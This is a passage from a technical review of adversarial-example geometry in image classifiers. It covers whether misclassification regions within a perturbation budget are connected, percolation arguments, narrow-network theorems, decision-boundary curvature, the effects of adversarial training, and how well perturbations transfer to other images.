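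The third step is only plausible, because nothing guarantees a misclassified point on the faces that matter. A tiny ReLU network shows how the chain can break. Suppose that the wrong class's lead depends on a single direction t in the input space:

g(t) = R(t + 1) − 2R(t) + R(t − 1) − ½

where R is the ReLU function. The graph is a tent that peaks at t = 0, and the label is wrong only between −½ and ½. The pieces from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 each contain half of this stretch, and the halves join at t = 0, just as in the second step. A second tent centred at t = 5 adds another stretch of errors, from 4.5 to 5.5. The network is still continuous and piecewise linear, but no path of errors joins the two stretches. The polytope argument explains how a region of errors can extend beyond one polytope, but it is equally compatible with isolated pockets.

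In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines (2026) proved that a polytope in a fully connected ReLU network with n inputs has on average at most 2n neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. For CIFAR-10 that limit is 6,144, so a region of errors may have many faces to spread across. Gaines also bounded the number of faces that the shortest route between any two polytopes has to cross. This bound does not depend on n, even though the number of polytopes grows exponentially with n. But the results cover all polytopes regardless of label, so a short route between two perturbations may pass through images that the network classifies correctly.

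### When two wrong classes meet within the budget

If the scores are affine across the whole ball, we can say exactly when two wrong classes meet. Suppose "dog" outscores "cat" where u·δ ≥ d, and "frog" outscores "cat" where v·δ ≥ d. Here u and v are directions of length 1, d is the distance from the original image to each boundary, and c = u·v is the cosine of the angle between the directions. A perturbation in both half-spaces satisfies

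(u + v)·δ ≥ 2d

The left side is at most ‖u + v‖ times ‖δ‖, and ‖u + v‖ = √(2 + 2c). So δ must have a length of at least 2d/√(2 + 2c), which simplifies to d√(2/(1 + c)). The point d(u + v)/(1 + c) lies in both half-spaces and has exactly this length. The half-spaces therefore meet within an ℓ2 budget if and only if

ε ≥ d √(2/(1 + c))

If the "dog" and "frog" regions of the ball meet, two straight segments through a shared point connect any "dog" perturbation to any "frog" perturbation, because each region is the intersection of a half-space with the ball and is therefore convex. If the two regions do not meet, and no third class's region connects them, no path exists.

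| Angle between u and v | c | Smallest budget that connects the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | d |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.15d |
| 90° | 0 | 1.41d |
| 120° | −0.5 | 2d |
| 150° | −0.87 | 3.9d |
| 180° | −1 | none |

The 90° row corresponds to the earlier half-plane example. If the boundaries are at different distances d and D, with d < D, the smallest budget is D when c is at least d/D. Otherwise it is √((d² + D² − 2cdD)/(1 − c²)).

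There is some reason to expect angles well below 90°. In an affine classifier, u points along w_dog − w_cat and v along w_frog − w_cat, where w_k is the vector of pixel weights for class k. Both directions contain −w_cat, because lowering the score for "cat" helps either attack. If all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same angle, c is exactly 0.5. The regions for the two classes then meet once the budget is 15% larger than the margin. With ten classes and all nine wrong ones at distance d, a budget of 1.34d allows a single perturbation that puts every wrong class ahead of the right one, and the whole misclassification region is then star-shaped around that perturbation. Real classes are less symmetrical, but the shared term makes boundaries that face opposite ways less likely.

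Under this condition, perturbations are easy to connect when the budget is much larger than the margin. In the ImageNet tests by Kim and colleagues, perturbations seemed to keep working at about a third of their full strength, which suggests that ε is about 3d. At that ratio, two classes meet unless their boundaries face within about 39 degrees of opposite directions. For the undefended ResNet-50 discussed earlier, whose median margin was about one-nineteenth of the budget, the figure is about 6 degrees. At ε = 1.1d, the classes meet only if their boundaries face directions within about 49 degrees of each other. The condition therefore predicts the almost perfect single-image scores, but those scores come from tests where the budget was much larger than the margin.

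The formula's weak point is its assumption that the scores are affine across the ball. The nearly orthogonal perturbations from Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs already give reason to doubt this. A ball can cross many polytopes, and bends in the boundary can bring two regions of errors together or keep them apart. The formula is best read as a rough guide to where paths should start to fail.

### Percolation in high dimensions

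Vrabel and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on the number of dimensions instead of the margin. It comes from percolation theory, which began as a way to describe porous materials. The theory models them as an infinite grid in which each cell is open with probability p, independently of the others. If p is low, the open cells form only small clusters. Above a critical probability p_c, some of them link up into an infinite cluster.

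The critical probability falls quickly as dimensions are added. Heydenreich and Matzke (2019), in *Expansion for the critical point of site percolation*, list numerical values of 0.593 in two dimensions, 0.312 in three and 0.047 in twelve. They also proved that, for large n,

p_c = 1/(2n) + (5/2)/(2n)² + (31/4)/(2n)³ + smaller terms

The first term reflects the number of neighbours. A cell in an n-dimensional grid shares faces with 2n others, and a cluster can keep growing only if about one of these neighbours is open on average. According to *Effect of Dimensionality on the Percolation Thresholds of Various d-Dimensional Lattices* (2013), the threshold on a checkerboard lattice, where each site has roughly 2n² neighbours, likewise approaches 1/(2n²).

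Vrabel and colleagues apply this to a network with random weights, whose output they simplify to a single number between 0 and 1:

1. The output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Cut the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly varies within any of them.
2. Label each cube with a narrow interval that contains its outputs. The intervals overlap, so that two nearly equal outputs do not end up with different labels just because they fall on either side of a dividing line.
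3. Link cubes that share both a face and an interval. A chain of linked cubes contains a path along which the output stays within the interval.
4. Treat the labels as independent, with each interval about as likely as it is wide.

The fourth step turns the question into ordinary percolation. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and the critical probability is about 0.00016. An interval of width 0.001 has a probability of about 0.001, six times the threshold, so each cube has about six neighbours with the same label. A standard approximation for the probability P that such a cube belongs to the infinite cluster is

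P = 1 − exp(−2npP)

which gives P ≈ 0.998. (Vrabel and colleagues use n neighbours in place of 2n, which gives about 0.94.) In two dimensions, a label probability of 0.001 would leave nearly every cube isolated, and it exceeds the threshold only above roughly 500 dimensions. They conjecture that, as n grows, the probability that two random inputs with similar outputs are connected approaches 1 exponentially fast.

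### Problems with independence

Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is unrealistic, so they state a conjecture rather than a theorem. Because the network is continuous, its outputs on neighbouring cubes are nearly the same. They argue that such positive correlations should make connections more likely than the independence assumption implies.

Work on correlated percolation gives this some support. Drewitz and Rodriguez (2013), in *High-dimensional asymptotics for percolation of Gaussian free field level sets*, studied when the points above a given height link up in a random landscape on a grid, where the heights at different points are correlated. They proved that the critical density still falls roughly as 1/n. So the high-dimensional effect can survive strong correlations, although a random neural network is a different kind of landscape.

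But positive correlation alone does not guarantee a connecting path. In the two-tent network, almost every cube has the same label as its neighbours, but the two stretches of errors are separate. Adding thousands of pixels that do not affect the output would not connect them.

The number of pixels can also change without changing which images are connected. Suppose a classifier takes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, averages each block of four pixels, and passes the result to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It has four times as many inputs as that network, so its percolation threshold is a quarter as high. Yet two large images are connected through images with the same label exactly when their averaged versions are, so the lower threshold does not make them easier to connect. The number of directions in which the output varies independently must matter more than n. Nobody has shown that image networks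 have the roughly 500 such directions that this example needs.

It is also doubtful that, for every interval, the chance of an output falling in it roughly equals its width. The loop-filling experiments showed that an untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so outputs very close to 1 for a chosen class may be much rarer than one in a thousand.

The argument fits misclassification regions within a budget even less well. If errors occurred independently in fewer than about 0.016% of the cubes, percolation theory would predict small isolated clusters, much like the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described. But a half-space at distance ε/3 from the center of a 3,072-dimensional ℓ2 ball of radius ε takes up only about 10⁻⁸⁰ of the ball's volume, and that part of the ball is connected. Errors can thus be extremely rare and still form a single connected region, because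 they lie next to other errors, which the independent model doesn't account for.

### The test on an untrained network

Vrabel and colleagues tested whether connecting paths exist in an untrained network. They used a ResNet-18 with random weights, adapted to CIFAR-10-sized images. Because an untrained network can't reliably classify real images, they created the two endpoints by starting from random noise and optimising each input until the loss for a chosen class was below 0.0005. To make the two inputs differ, they penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels in only one of them.

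The straight path between the inputs had a loss barrier. One round of the bypass method described earlier split the path into two segments, each with a smaller barrier, and a second round removed those barriers. The final path had four straight segments and a loss below 0.001 throughout, so a connection can exist without training.

The test is weak evidence for percolation in particular, because it covers only one pair of endpoints, and they came from an optimiser, whereas the conjecture concerns random inputs. The method also failed to produce suitable endpoints on an untrained GoogLeNet, whose input has 150,528 dimensions. Vrabel and colleagues think the high dimension was probably the reason. So the conjecture remains untested in this larger space, where connections should be most common if it is true.

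Percolation also does not explain why paths in trained networks are so nearly straight. Vrabel and colleagues followed ResNet-18 through training, using five pairs of optimised inputs for each class. The average barrier on the straight path fell early in training, then levelled off while the results became more variable. They suggest that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, an example of implicit regularisation, but they call their ideas about the mechanism speculative. Loops are also harder to fill in random networks than in trained ones, which suggests that training simplifies the regions.

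### Theorems about narrow networks

For some networks, the architecture alone guarantees connected decision regions. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected under three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than the input has values.
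- The activation function is continuous, always increasing, and can produce any real number. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, qualifies.
- The weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank, so that each layer can produce outputs in every direction of its own space.

The proof starts at the last layer, where each class occupies a convex set, and works backwards to the input space. Undoing an activation function changes the set's shape but keeps it connected. Undoing a linear map onto a space of equal or lower dimension also keeps the set connected, extending it along any directions that the map collapses. Repeating these steps for every layer shows that the images in each class form a connected region.

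The last step can fail if a layer is wider than its input, because the outputs then form only a thin sheet within the wider space. A connected set can cross this sheet in two separate places, each corresponding to its own region of images. Nguyen and colleagues found that one extra unit can be enough to cause this. In their test, a network with two inputs and three hidden units learned a disconnected region, which two hidden units could not produce.

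The theorem does not hold for ordinary ReLU, and Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs and two units in every layer. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, by Hans-Peter Beise, Steve Dias Da Cruz and Udo Schröder, proves a weaker result that covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded. A region may have several pieces, but other labels cannot completely enclose any of them.

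This rules out an isolated pocket inside the perturbation ball, because any piece of a wrong class's region within the ball must reach the ball's surface, but the region could still form two separate caps on opposite sides. Beise and colleagues give an example of a narrow ReLU network whose decision region is disconnected within a square, and note that the example also works with leaky ReLU. So even the first theorem does not guarantee a connecting path within the perturbation budget.

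A forced connection can also create adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues made a dataset from one handwritten digit 1. One class contained copies rotated by up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the other contained copies rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The natural region for the second class has two parts, one for each direction of rotation. But their network had 784 hidden units, as many as the image has pixels, so by the theorem the region had to be connected.

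They took one image from each part and joined them by two straight segments, which met at an adversarial image that looked like the nearly upright class. The network confidently assigned the strongly rotated class at 10,000 evenly spaced steps on each segment, although many of the images looked nearly upright. They concluded that making a network narrower does not make it safer. A network that cannot separate two parts of a class has to connect them somewhere, and here the connection ran through images that resembled the other class.

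### Why width does not explain the observed paths

The networks in the path experiments do not meet the width conditions. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels. In Kim and colleagues' version, this layer keeps the full 32 by 32 resolution of CIFAR-10, so it produces 65,536 values from 3,072 inputs, about 21 times as many. So neither theorem applies to this network, regardless of its later layers. The theorems do not cover the vision transformer either, because attention is not an activation function applied to one number at a time.

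Beyond the limit, the architecture rules out very little. *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites a proof that deep ReLU networks only one unit wider than the input can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Some of these functions have isolated pockets of errors. If wide networks still have connected regions, the cause must be training, the data or the size of the perturbation budget.

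The data may not require complicated regions. Beise and colleagues trained networks to separate a sphere from a larger one around it, which requires an enclosed region. They succeeded only with layers wider than the input. On MNIST and two similar datasets, networks much narrower than the input could label every training image correctly. A wide network trained on such images could have enclosed regions, but labeling the images correctly doesn't require them.

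### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes with shared faces | connected regions of errors that cross many polytopes | errors confined to small clusters of polytopes |
| Overlapping half-spaces | easy connections when ε is several times the margin, and frequent failures when ε is barely above it | frequent failures at large ε, or equal success at both |
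| Percolation | connections in untrained networks, more often as the number of independent directions grows | many pairs in large untrained networks that no search can join |
| Narrow layers | no enclosed pockets when every layer is at most as wide as the input | equally good connections in wide networks |

The last row concerns whether width causes the observed paths, since no experiment could refute the theorems themselves. Connections are already common in wide networks, so width is not needed to explain them. For perturbations of one image, the half-space condition is the most useful of the four because it accounts for the budget and predicts where paths should fail.

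A direct test could start with one image and two wrong classes. Researchers could estimate the two distances and c from the gradients of the score differences near each boundary, then use the formula to predict the budget at which the classes should meet. They could then raise ε in small steps and search for a path at each one. If the affine approximation is roughly right, paths between the two classes should first appear near the predicted budget, unless a third class connects them at a smaller one.

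## Distance and curvature of the decision boundary, and what adversarial training changes

Whether a path within the budget joins two perturbations depends on the decision boundary's curvature and its distance from the image. Paiton and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 for networks with and without adversarial training.

### Searching in perpendicular directions

Their method looks for several short perturbations of one image, all at right angles to each other:

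1. Find a perturbation δ₁, as short as possible, that changes the label and keeps every pixel value valid.
2. Find the shortest such perturbation δ₂ that is also perpendicular to δ₁.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
4. Draw 100 random directions that mix the first m perturbations, and find where the label changes along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

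Each search minimises 1/L(x + δ, y) + λ‖δ‖. The first term falls as the loss rises, and λ sets how strongly the search favours short perturbations. The search may miss a nearer boundary, so the distances it finds are upper bounds.

Paiton and colleagues used 100 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after 50 directions per image. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. The adversarial training used a budget of 0.5, which is also the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

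If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first perturbation would point straight at it, and no perpendicular direction would reach it. With ten classes and affine scores, exact searches would find at most nine directions, because the nine score differences can change in only nine independent ways. The search found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundaries must bend around the image in many directions.

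### How slowly the distance grows

The table gives approximate median distances for the two ResNet-50 networks, interpolated from the share of images misclassified at lengths of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Direction | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 2nd | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| 5th | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| 10th | 0.17 | 1.50 |

In both networks, the perturbation in the tenth direction is less than twice as long as the one in the first, and most of the increase occurs over the first few directions. For the standard network, all 100 images had errors in at least ten perpendicular directions with perturbations no longer than 0.5.

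The boundary usually stays close between these directions too, apart from the occasional recesses described earlier. For one image and the standard network, Paiton and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times in the space spanned by all 50 perturbations. The average distance to the boundary was 0.093, less than a fifth of the budget, and it barely changed between repeats.

This is better evidence for connectedness than a wide neighbourhood around one perturbation. If the boundary is well within the budget in every direction of such a subspace, and the label stays wrong beyond the boundary, the errors form a shell around the image. A shell is connected in two or more dimensions, so a path through it could join any two adversarial perturbations in the subspace.

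However, the measurements do not show a complete shell. Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the samples for the standard network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundaries are more likely to fall outside the range, so the remaining distances may be too short on average. The halving procedure also finds only one change of label per direction, so it could miss a return to the correct label further out.

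Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict both the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, which they attribute to Szegedy and colleagues, and a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the decision boundary cause them. The evidence against narrow spikes is strong for CIFAR-10, because a spike would put the boundary close to the image in one direction but far away in neighboring directions. The evidence is less clear for MNIST, where many pixels are already fully dark or fully bright. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images, and most adversarial images lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid pixel range.

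### Curvature and its sign

Distances in separate directions do not determine whether the boundary bulges towards the image or away from it between two nearby points. Curvature does. Let F = z_y − z_k be the true class's score minus a wrong class's score, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them. At a boundary point, choose a direction v of length 1 along the surface. The plane through v and the perpendicular to the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature in direction v is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point. With a sign added, it is

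κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. With this sign, which follows from Paiton and colleagues' derivation, κ is positive where the boundary curls around the image and negative where it bends away. It is zero where the boundary is flat.

The principal curvatures are the values of κ in a particular set of perpendicular directions, including those where the surface bends most strongly each way. A boundary in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the mean curvature. At the boundary point nearest to the image, at distance d, no curvature can exceed 1/d, because a boundary that curved more tightly toward the image would come closer to it somewhere else. This limit doesn't apply to negative curvatures, where the boundary bends away from the image.

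In the preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two early convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network. The boundary was nearly flat along most principal directions and strongly curved along only a few. These curved directions partly overlapped between images. The researchers combined the most curved directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near other images.

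They then measured how much of various changes to an image lay within the 200 leading shared directions. Squaring each figure gives the share of that change's squared length that lies within those directions.

| Change to the image | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 41% | 36% |
| Random noise | 6% | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 1% |

The last row helps explain why the label often stays the same along a straight path between two photographs. Such a path runs almost entirely along directions in which the boundary is nearly flat. A straight path between two perturbations can run much further along the curved directions, so straight paths between photographs are a poor guide to those between perturbations.

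The preprint's text also reports a bias towards negative curvature near ordinary images, although one of its tables gives the opposite sign. Paiton and colleagues found the same bias in standard networks, using a formula they had checked on simple shapes.

One check compared the formulas on spheres, because a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the new formula was exact up to rounding, and a formula from a 2016 paper by Poole and others had an average error of 0.1. The preprint also contains a formula that uses the gradient without first scaling it to length 1, and its average error was about 150.

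The 2016 formula gives ten values for a surface that has only nine principal curvatures. Nine correct values and one false zero would account exactly for the average error of 0.1. Paiton and colleagues also accept that the earlier studies may have calculated curvature correctly in the cases they examined. The correction therefore casts more doubt on the exact curvatures reported in older work than on the finding that few directions are strongly curved.

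Their own measurements covered ten boundary points for each of 50 images. Because a ReLU network's boundary bends only at creases, they trained networks with ELU, a smoother activation function. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved more strongly within the space of the adversarial directions than in random subspaces. Boundaries between two test images had a smaller mean curvature than those reached by adversarial perturbations.

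### When a straight path crosses into the correct region

Take two points on the same smooth boundary, a short distance ℓ apart, and join them by a straight path. If κ is positive along the path, the boundary curls around the image and the path cuts through the correct region. If κ is negative, the path stays on the wrong side. Halfway along, its distance from the boundary is about

|κ|ℓ² / 8

For example, if the boundary has a radius of curvature of 1 and the points are 0.4 apart, the path enters the correct region to a depth of about 0.02. If both perturbations went at least 0.02 beyond the boundary, the path would stay out of that region. PGD perturbations usually use most of the budget, so on a standard network they go far past the nearest boundary, and slight curvature makes little difference. On an adversarially trained network, the boundary may be only just inside the budget, and the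 same curvature could cause the middle of the path to be classified correctly again.

The curvatures at each point have both signs, so the result also depends on the path's direction. Averaged over random directions along the surface, κ(v) equals the mean curvature, so the negative mean curvature in standard networks favours straight paths. The difference between two perturbations is not a random direction, but Paiton and colleagues found that curvature also tends to be negative within the space of the adversarial directions.

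These results apply to a path that crosses the boundary with one wrong class. Where the boundaries of two wrong classes meet, the correct region can have a corner, where curvature is not well defined. In the earlier example with "dog" and "frog" half-planes, both boundaries are flat, yet at d = 0.3 the straight path passes through "cat". The corner acts like positive curvature concentrated at one point, so measuring curvature on either side of it would give zero and would not show why the path fails.

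### What adversarial training changes

Mądry and colleagues' restarts showed that adversarial training lowers the highest loss PGD can reach within the budget. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, it also raised the median distance to the nearest error from 0.11 to 0.84. Perturbations within a budget of 0.5 still made the adversarially trained network misclassify 28 of the 100 images. Of those 28, only seven had a second, perpendicular error within the budget, and only four had ten.

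A perturbation longer than the budget is not always obvious to a person. One image of a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, but a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2. The perturbations of the adversarially trained network also seemed more meaningful. For example, some boats gained wheel-like shapes when the network labelled them as cars.

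The boundaries also became flatter, particularly close to the images and in the adversarial directions. The difference was smaller in random subspaces, where the boundaries were already fairly flat. The way a network was trained affected distance and curvature more than its architecture did.

Paiton and colleagues also recorded the wrong labels in the 50 directions and measured their variety by entropy, which is higher when the labels are more evenly spread. With ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the entropy for eight of the ten original classes, all except bird and ship, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. With the larger network, the entropy increased for only six classes and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66, so this effect is much less certain than the increase in margin. More varied labels create more places where two wrong classes can meet, and a flatter boundary does not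 remove the corners at those places.

#### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how closely the loss follows a straight-line forecast across the whole ball. (They are a different group from the one that built simplices of adversarial images.) Their measure is the largest error of that forecast:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

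"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps used in training. It measured γ, the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the perturbation ball. With one or two steps, γ was around 10. With four or more, it was around 0.1, so the loss was almost linear across the ball. Penalising γ directly also made networks robust. An ImageNet network trained this way kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, and training was five times faster than adversarial training.

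The definition of γ limits how far the loss can dip along a straight path. At every point on the path, the loss differs from the linear forecast by at most γ, and the same is true at both ends. Combining these limits gives

L(x + (1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂) ≥ (1 − t)L(x + δ₁) + tL(x + δ₂) − 2γ

With γ at 0.1, the loss can fall at most 0.2 below the weighted average of its values at the two ends, so a straight path on such a network has almost no loss barrier. This assumes that the measured γ is close to the true maximum. Qin and colleagues estimated γ with 50 gradient steps on training images, and it could be larger for images on which attacks succeed.

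Even so, a small loss barrier does not guarantee that the label stays wrong along the path. Suppose the correct label is "cat". At one end of the path, "dog" scores 0.2 above "cat" and "frog" scores 0.4 below "cat", and at the other end "dog" and "frog" swap scores. If the scores change linearly, the loss falls only from 1.06 at both ends to 1.03 halfway. But both wrong classes score 0.1 below "cat" at the midpoint, and the classifier labels the image correctly throughout the middle third of the path. Losses in this range are typical of images that barely cross the boundary.

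#### How far the boundary moves

If adversarial training pushes the boundary away from images, the boundary might end up in the wrong place. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on this displacement for an idealised two-class problem in which training can choose any decision region, not just those a particular network can represent. They compare the resulting classifier with the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point.

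Under further conditions on the data, the distance between the two decision regions is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. This distance is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other. An earlier bound by two of the same authors was proportional to ε^(1/(D+2)), where D is the number of dimensions. With D = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 0.9985, so reducing ε would barely lower the bound.

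The new result describes how displacement scales, but it gives no usable figure for an image classifier. The constants still typically grow with the number of dimensions, D. The version for finite data requires on the order of ε^(−CD) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.5 and D = 3,072, that is at least about 10^1387 samples.

The median margin in the ResNet-50 comparison grew by about 0.73, more than the training budget of 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem because Morris and colleagues measure displacement from the ideal boundary. A standard network's boundary can be far from the ideal one, so adversarial training can move it a long way and still bring it closer to the ideal.

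### Barriers between models

In weight space, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that barriers in robust loss (rises in the loss on attacked images) were more pronounced on paths with an adversarially trained network at one or both ends. They extended the comparison described earlier to three kinds of pair on CIFAR-10: two standard networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, and two adversarially trained. They joined each pair with a curve fitted to keep the ordinary loss low. When they attacked nine networks along each curve with ten-step PGD, all three curves had a barrier.

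The robust loss along these curves correlated strongly with the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue, λ, is the strongest upward curvature of the loss around an image. If a quadratic approximation holds and the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature, the highest loss within an ℓ2 budget is

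L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖ + ½ε²λ

When the ordinary loss is constant along the curve, a larger λ goes with a larger robust loss. The networks in the middle of the curve are therefore both less robust and more sharply curved in pixel space, even though they perform well on unaltered images.

Some of this barrier comes from how the researchers fitted the curve. When Zhao and colleagues fitted it using adversarial training instead of ordinary training, they could find robust paths between two adversarially trained networks. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, published the same year, Tatro, Chen and colleagues identified the order of the units as another cause. When two networks learn similar features but store them in different units, a path between their weights mixes features that do not correspond.

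Neuron alignment reorders the second network's units to match the first's, without changing the second network's outputs. For each layer, it computes the correlation on training images between the outputs of each unit in one network and each unit in the other, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

Tatro and colleagues then fitted curves between pairs of adversarially trained networks, minimising the loss under attack. Aligning the networks first greatly reduced the barrier in this loss. On CIFAR-100, the network midway between two aligned ResNet32 networks was more accurate than the endpoints, by 5.3 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.3 points under attack. Tatro and colleagues attribute most of the barrier between robust networks to the order of the units. They did not test the barrier between a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

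Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, also found that pairs of adversarially trained networks were less well connected than standard pairs. They showed that training with larger perturbation budgets led to sharper minima in weight space, where a small change to the weights in the most sensitive direction raised the error under attack and substantially changed the perturbations that PGD found. Adversarial training can thus make the loss flatter as the pixels change but more sharply curved as the weights change.

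### The missing test within a budget

The direct test would take an adversarially trained network, join two successful perturbations of one image by a path within the perturbation budget, and check the labels along it. A search of arXiv papers from 2025 on found no such test. Kim and colleagues used an adversarially trained network only to compare attack success rates, not for their path tests. Mądry and colleagues reported the loss between perturbations but not the labels, and Balasubramanian and colleagues' high-confidence triangles extend far beyond any usual budget.

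The closest evidence comes from Paiton and colleagues, who sampled between perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary varied less between those directions in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, which should make paths easier to find. But many of these boundaries lie beyond the usual perturbation budget, so an attacker limited to that budget cannot use them.

The distances suggest that a test would be most informative on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. For 16 of the 28 images that it misclassified within a budget of 0.5, the nearest error was more than 0.25 away. That is over half the budget, the range in which the straight path fails in the half-plane example. For the standard network, the median distance was less than a quarter of the budget, so the straight path is much less likely to fail.

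The 21 images with only one direction inside the budget allow a simpler test. Suppose the search missed no errors perpendicular to δ₁ within the budget. The changes perpendicular to δ₁ form a flat slice through the middle of the ball, and the classifier would label every image in that slice correctly, so no path of errors could cross it. Researchers could then attack only the opposite half of the ball, where δ·δ₁ is negative. If the attack succeeded, the misclassification region inside the ball would have at least two separate pieces. To prove this for a small network, a verifier would have to show that the slice contains no errors.

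## Does a point on the path fool other images?

A perturbation made for one photograph may also fool the network on other photographs. Kim and colleagues called this transferability and tested it for points on their optimised curves. They tested the new images on the same network, so their figures do not measure whether a perturbation also fools a different network, which is another common meaning of "transferability".

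The table gives the percentage of unseen CIFAR-10 images on which the perturbations succeeded. The figure for an average path point comes from the average number of points that succeeded on each image, which was 12.7 out of 50 in the first row.

| Images used to fit the curve | Norm | Average of the two ends | Average path point | At least one of 50 path points | A path point but neither end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
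| one | ℓ∞ | 20.3 | 25.4 | 34.7 | 8.6 |
| two, same class | ℓ∞ | 20.4 | 29.2 | 39.7 | 11.8 |
| two, different classes | ℓ∞ | 22.0 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| one | ℓ2 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| one | ℓ1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

### Fifty attempts against one

Kim and colleagues compare the success rate of the whole path with the average success rate of its ends. In the first row, the path's rate is 34.7% and the ends' average is 20.3%, a gap of 14.4 percentage points. But the path gets 50 attempts at each image, while each end gets only one.

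On 8.6% of the images, a path point fooled the network but neither end did. On another 26.1%, a path point and at least one end both fooled it. Counting the images on which either end succeeded therefore gives at least 26.1%, so at least 5.8 percentage points of the gap come from averaging the two ends' success rates instead.

Comparing single points is more useful for an attacker who has to pick one perturbation in advance. By that measure, the path raised the success rate from 20.3% to about 25.4%. The gain was larger for curves fitted to two images, but those curves were fitted using one more image than either end. With the ℓ2 norm, the gain was less than one percentage point in all three settings. These figures are averages, and an attacker with spare images could look for a better-than-average point.

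Researchers could test whether a path's 50 attempts are unusually good by running PGD 50 times from random starts and counting the images on which at least one run succeeds. PGD runs end at very different perturbations, so together they would probably also succeed on more images than any one run.

The five-point gain for a single perturbation may simply come from more computation, since fitting the curve takes 600 gradient calculations, compared with 40 for each PGD run. A control point far outside the ball would also push the change in almost every pixel value to the ℓ∞ limit in the middle of the curve, while PGD may leave some changes smaller, and larger changes should fool the network on more images. ℓ2 perturbations from PGD usually have the full permitted length already, which would explain why the path added so little under the ℓ2 limit. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that the curve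 passes through flatter regions of high loss.

On ImageNet, the success rates are too small to support a comparison. The ends fooled the network on at most 1.0% of unseen images on average, and the best result for a whole path was 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.7. For one image and the ℓ2 norm, the path's success rate averaged 0.5% across 20 curves, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A single success in 200 trials, with ten test images per curve, would produce the same two numbers.

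### Fooling two images without fooling a third

Points on the paired ImageNet curves can fool the network on the images the curves were fitted to but fail on almost all others. With the ℓ∞ norm, 98.9% of the points on curves fitted to two images of Egyptian cats fooled the network on both, but an average point on the same curves fooled it on only about 0.2% of unseen images.

A linear model explains how this can happen. Let u_i be the direction, with length 1, from image i to its nearest decision boundary, at distance d. Suppose the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions is c. A single perturbation that crosses the boundaries of all n images needs an ℓ2 length of at least

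d √( n / (1 + (n − 1)c) )

For n = 2, this is the earlier condition for two wrong classes to meet. If c = 0, the images have no direction in common, and the required length is d√n. The straight-path tests on ImageNet suggested a budget of roughly 3d. With that budget, one perturbation could fool the network on nine unrelated images and have no effect on a tenth.

The effect on a new image depends on how far the perturbation moves it towards its own boundary. If a perturbation of length ε fits n images equally well, that distance is

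ε · c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

This equals cε for one image and approaches √c · ε as the number of images grows. Fitting more images therefore helps with new ones only if c is above zero, and each extra image helps less than the last.

### Adding auxiliary images

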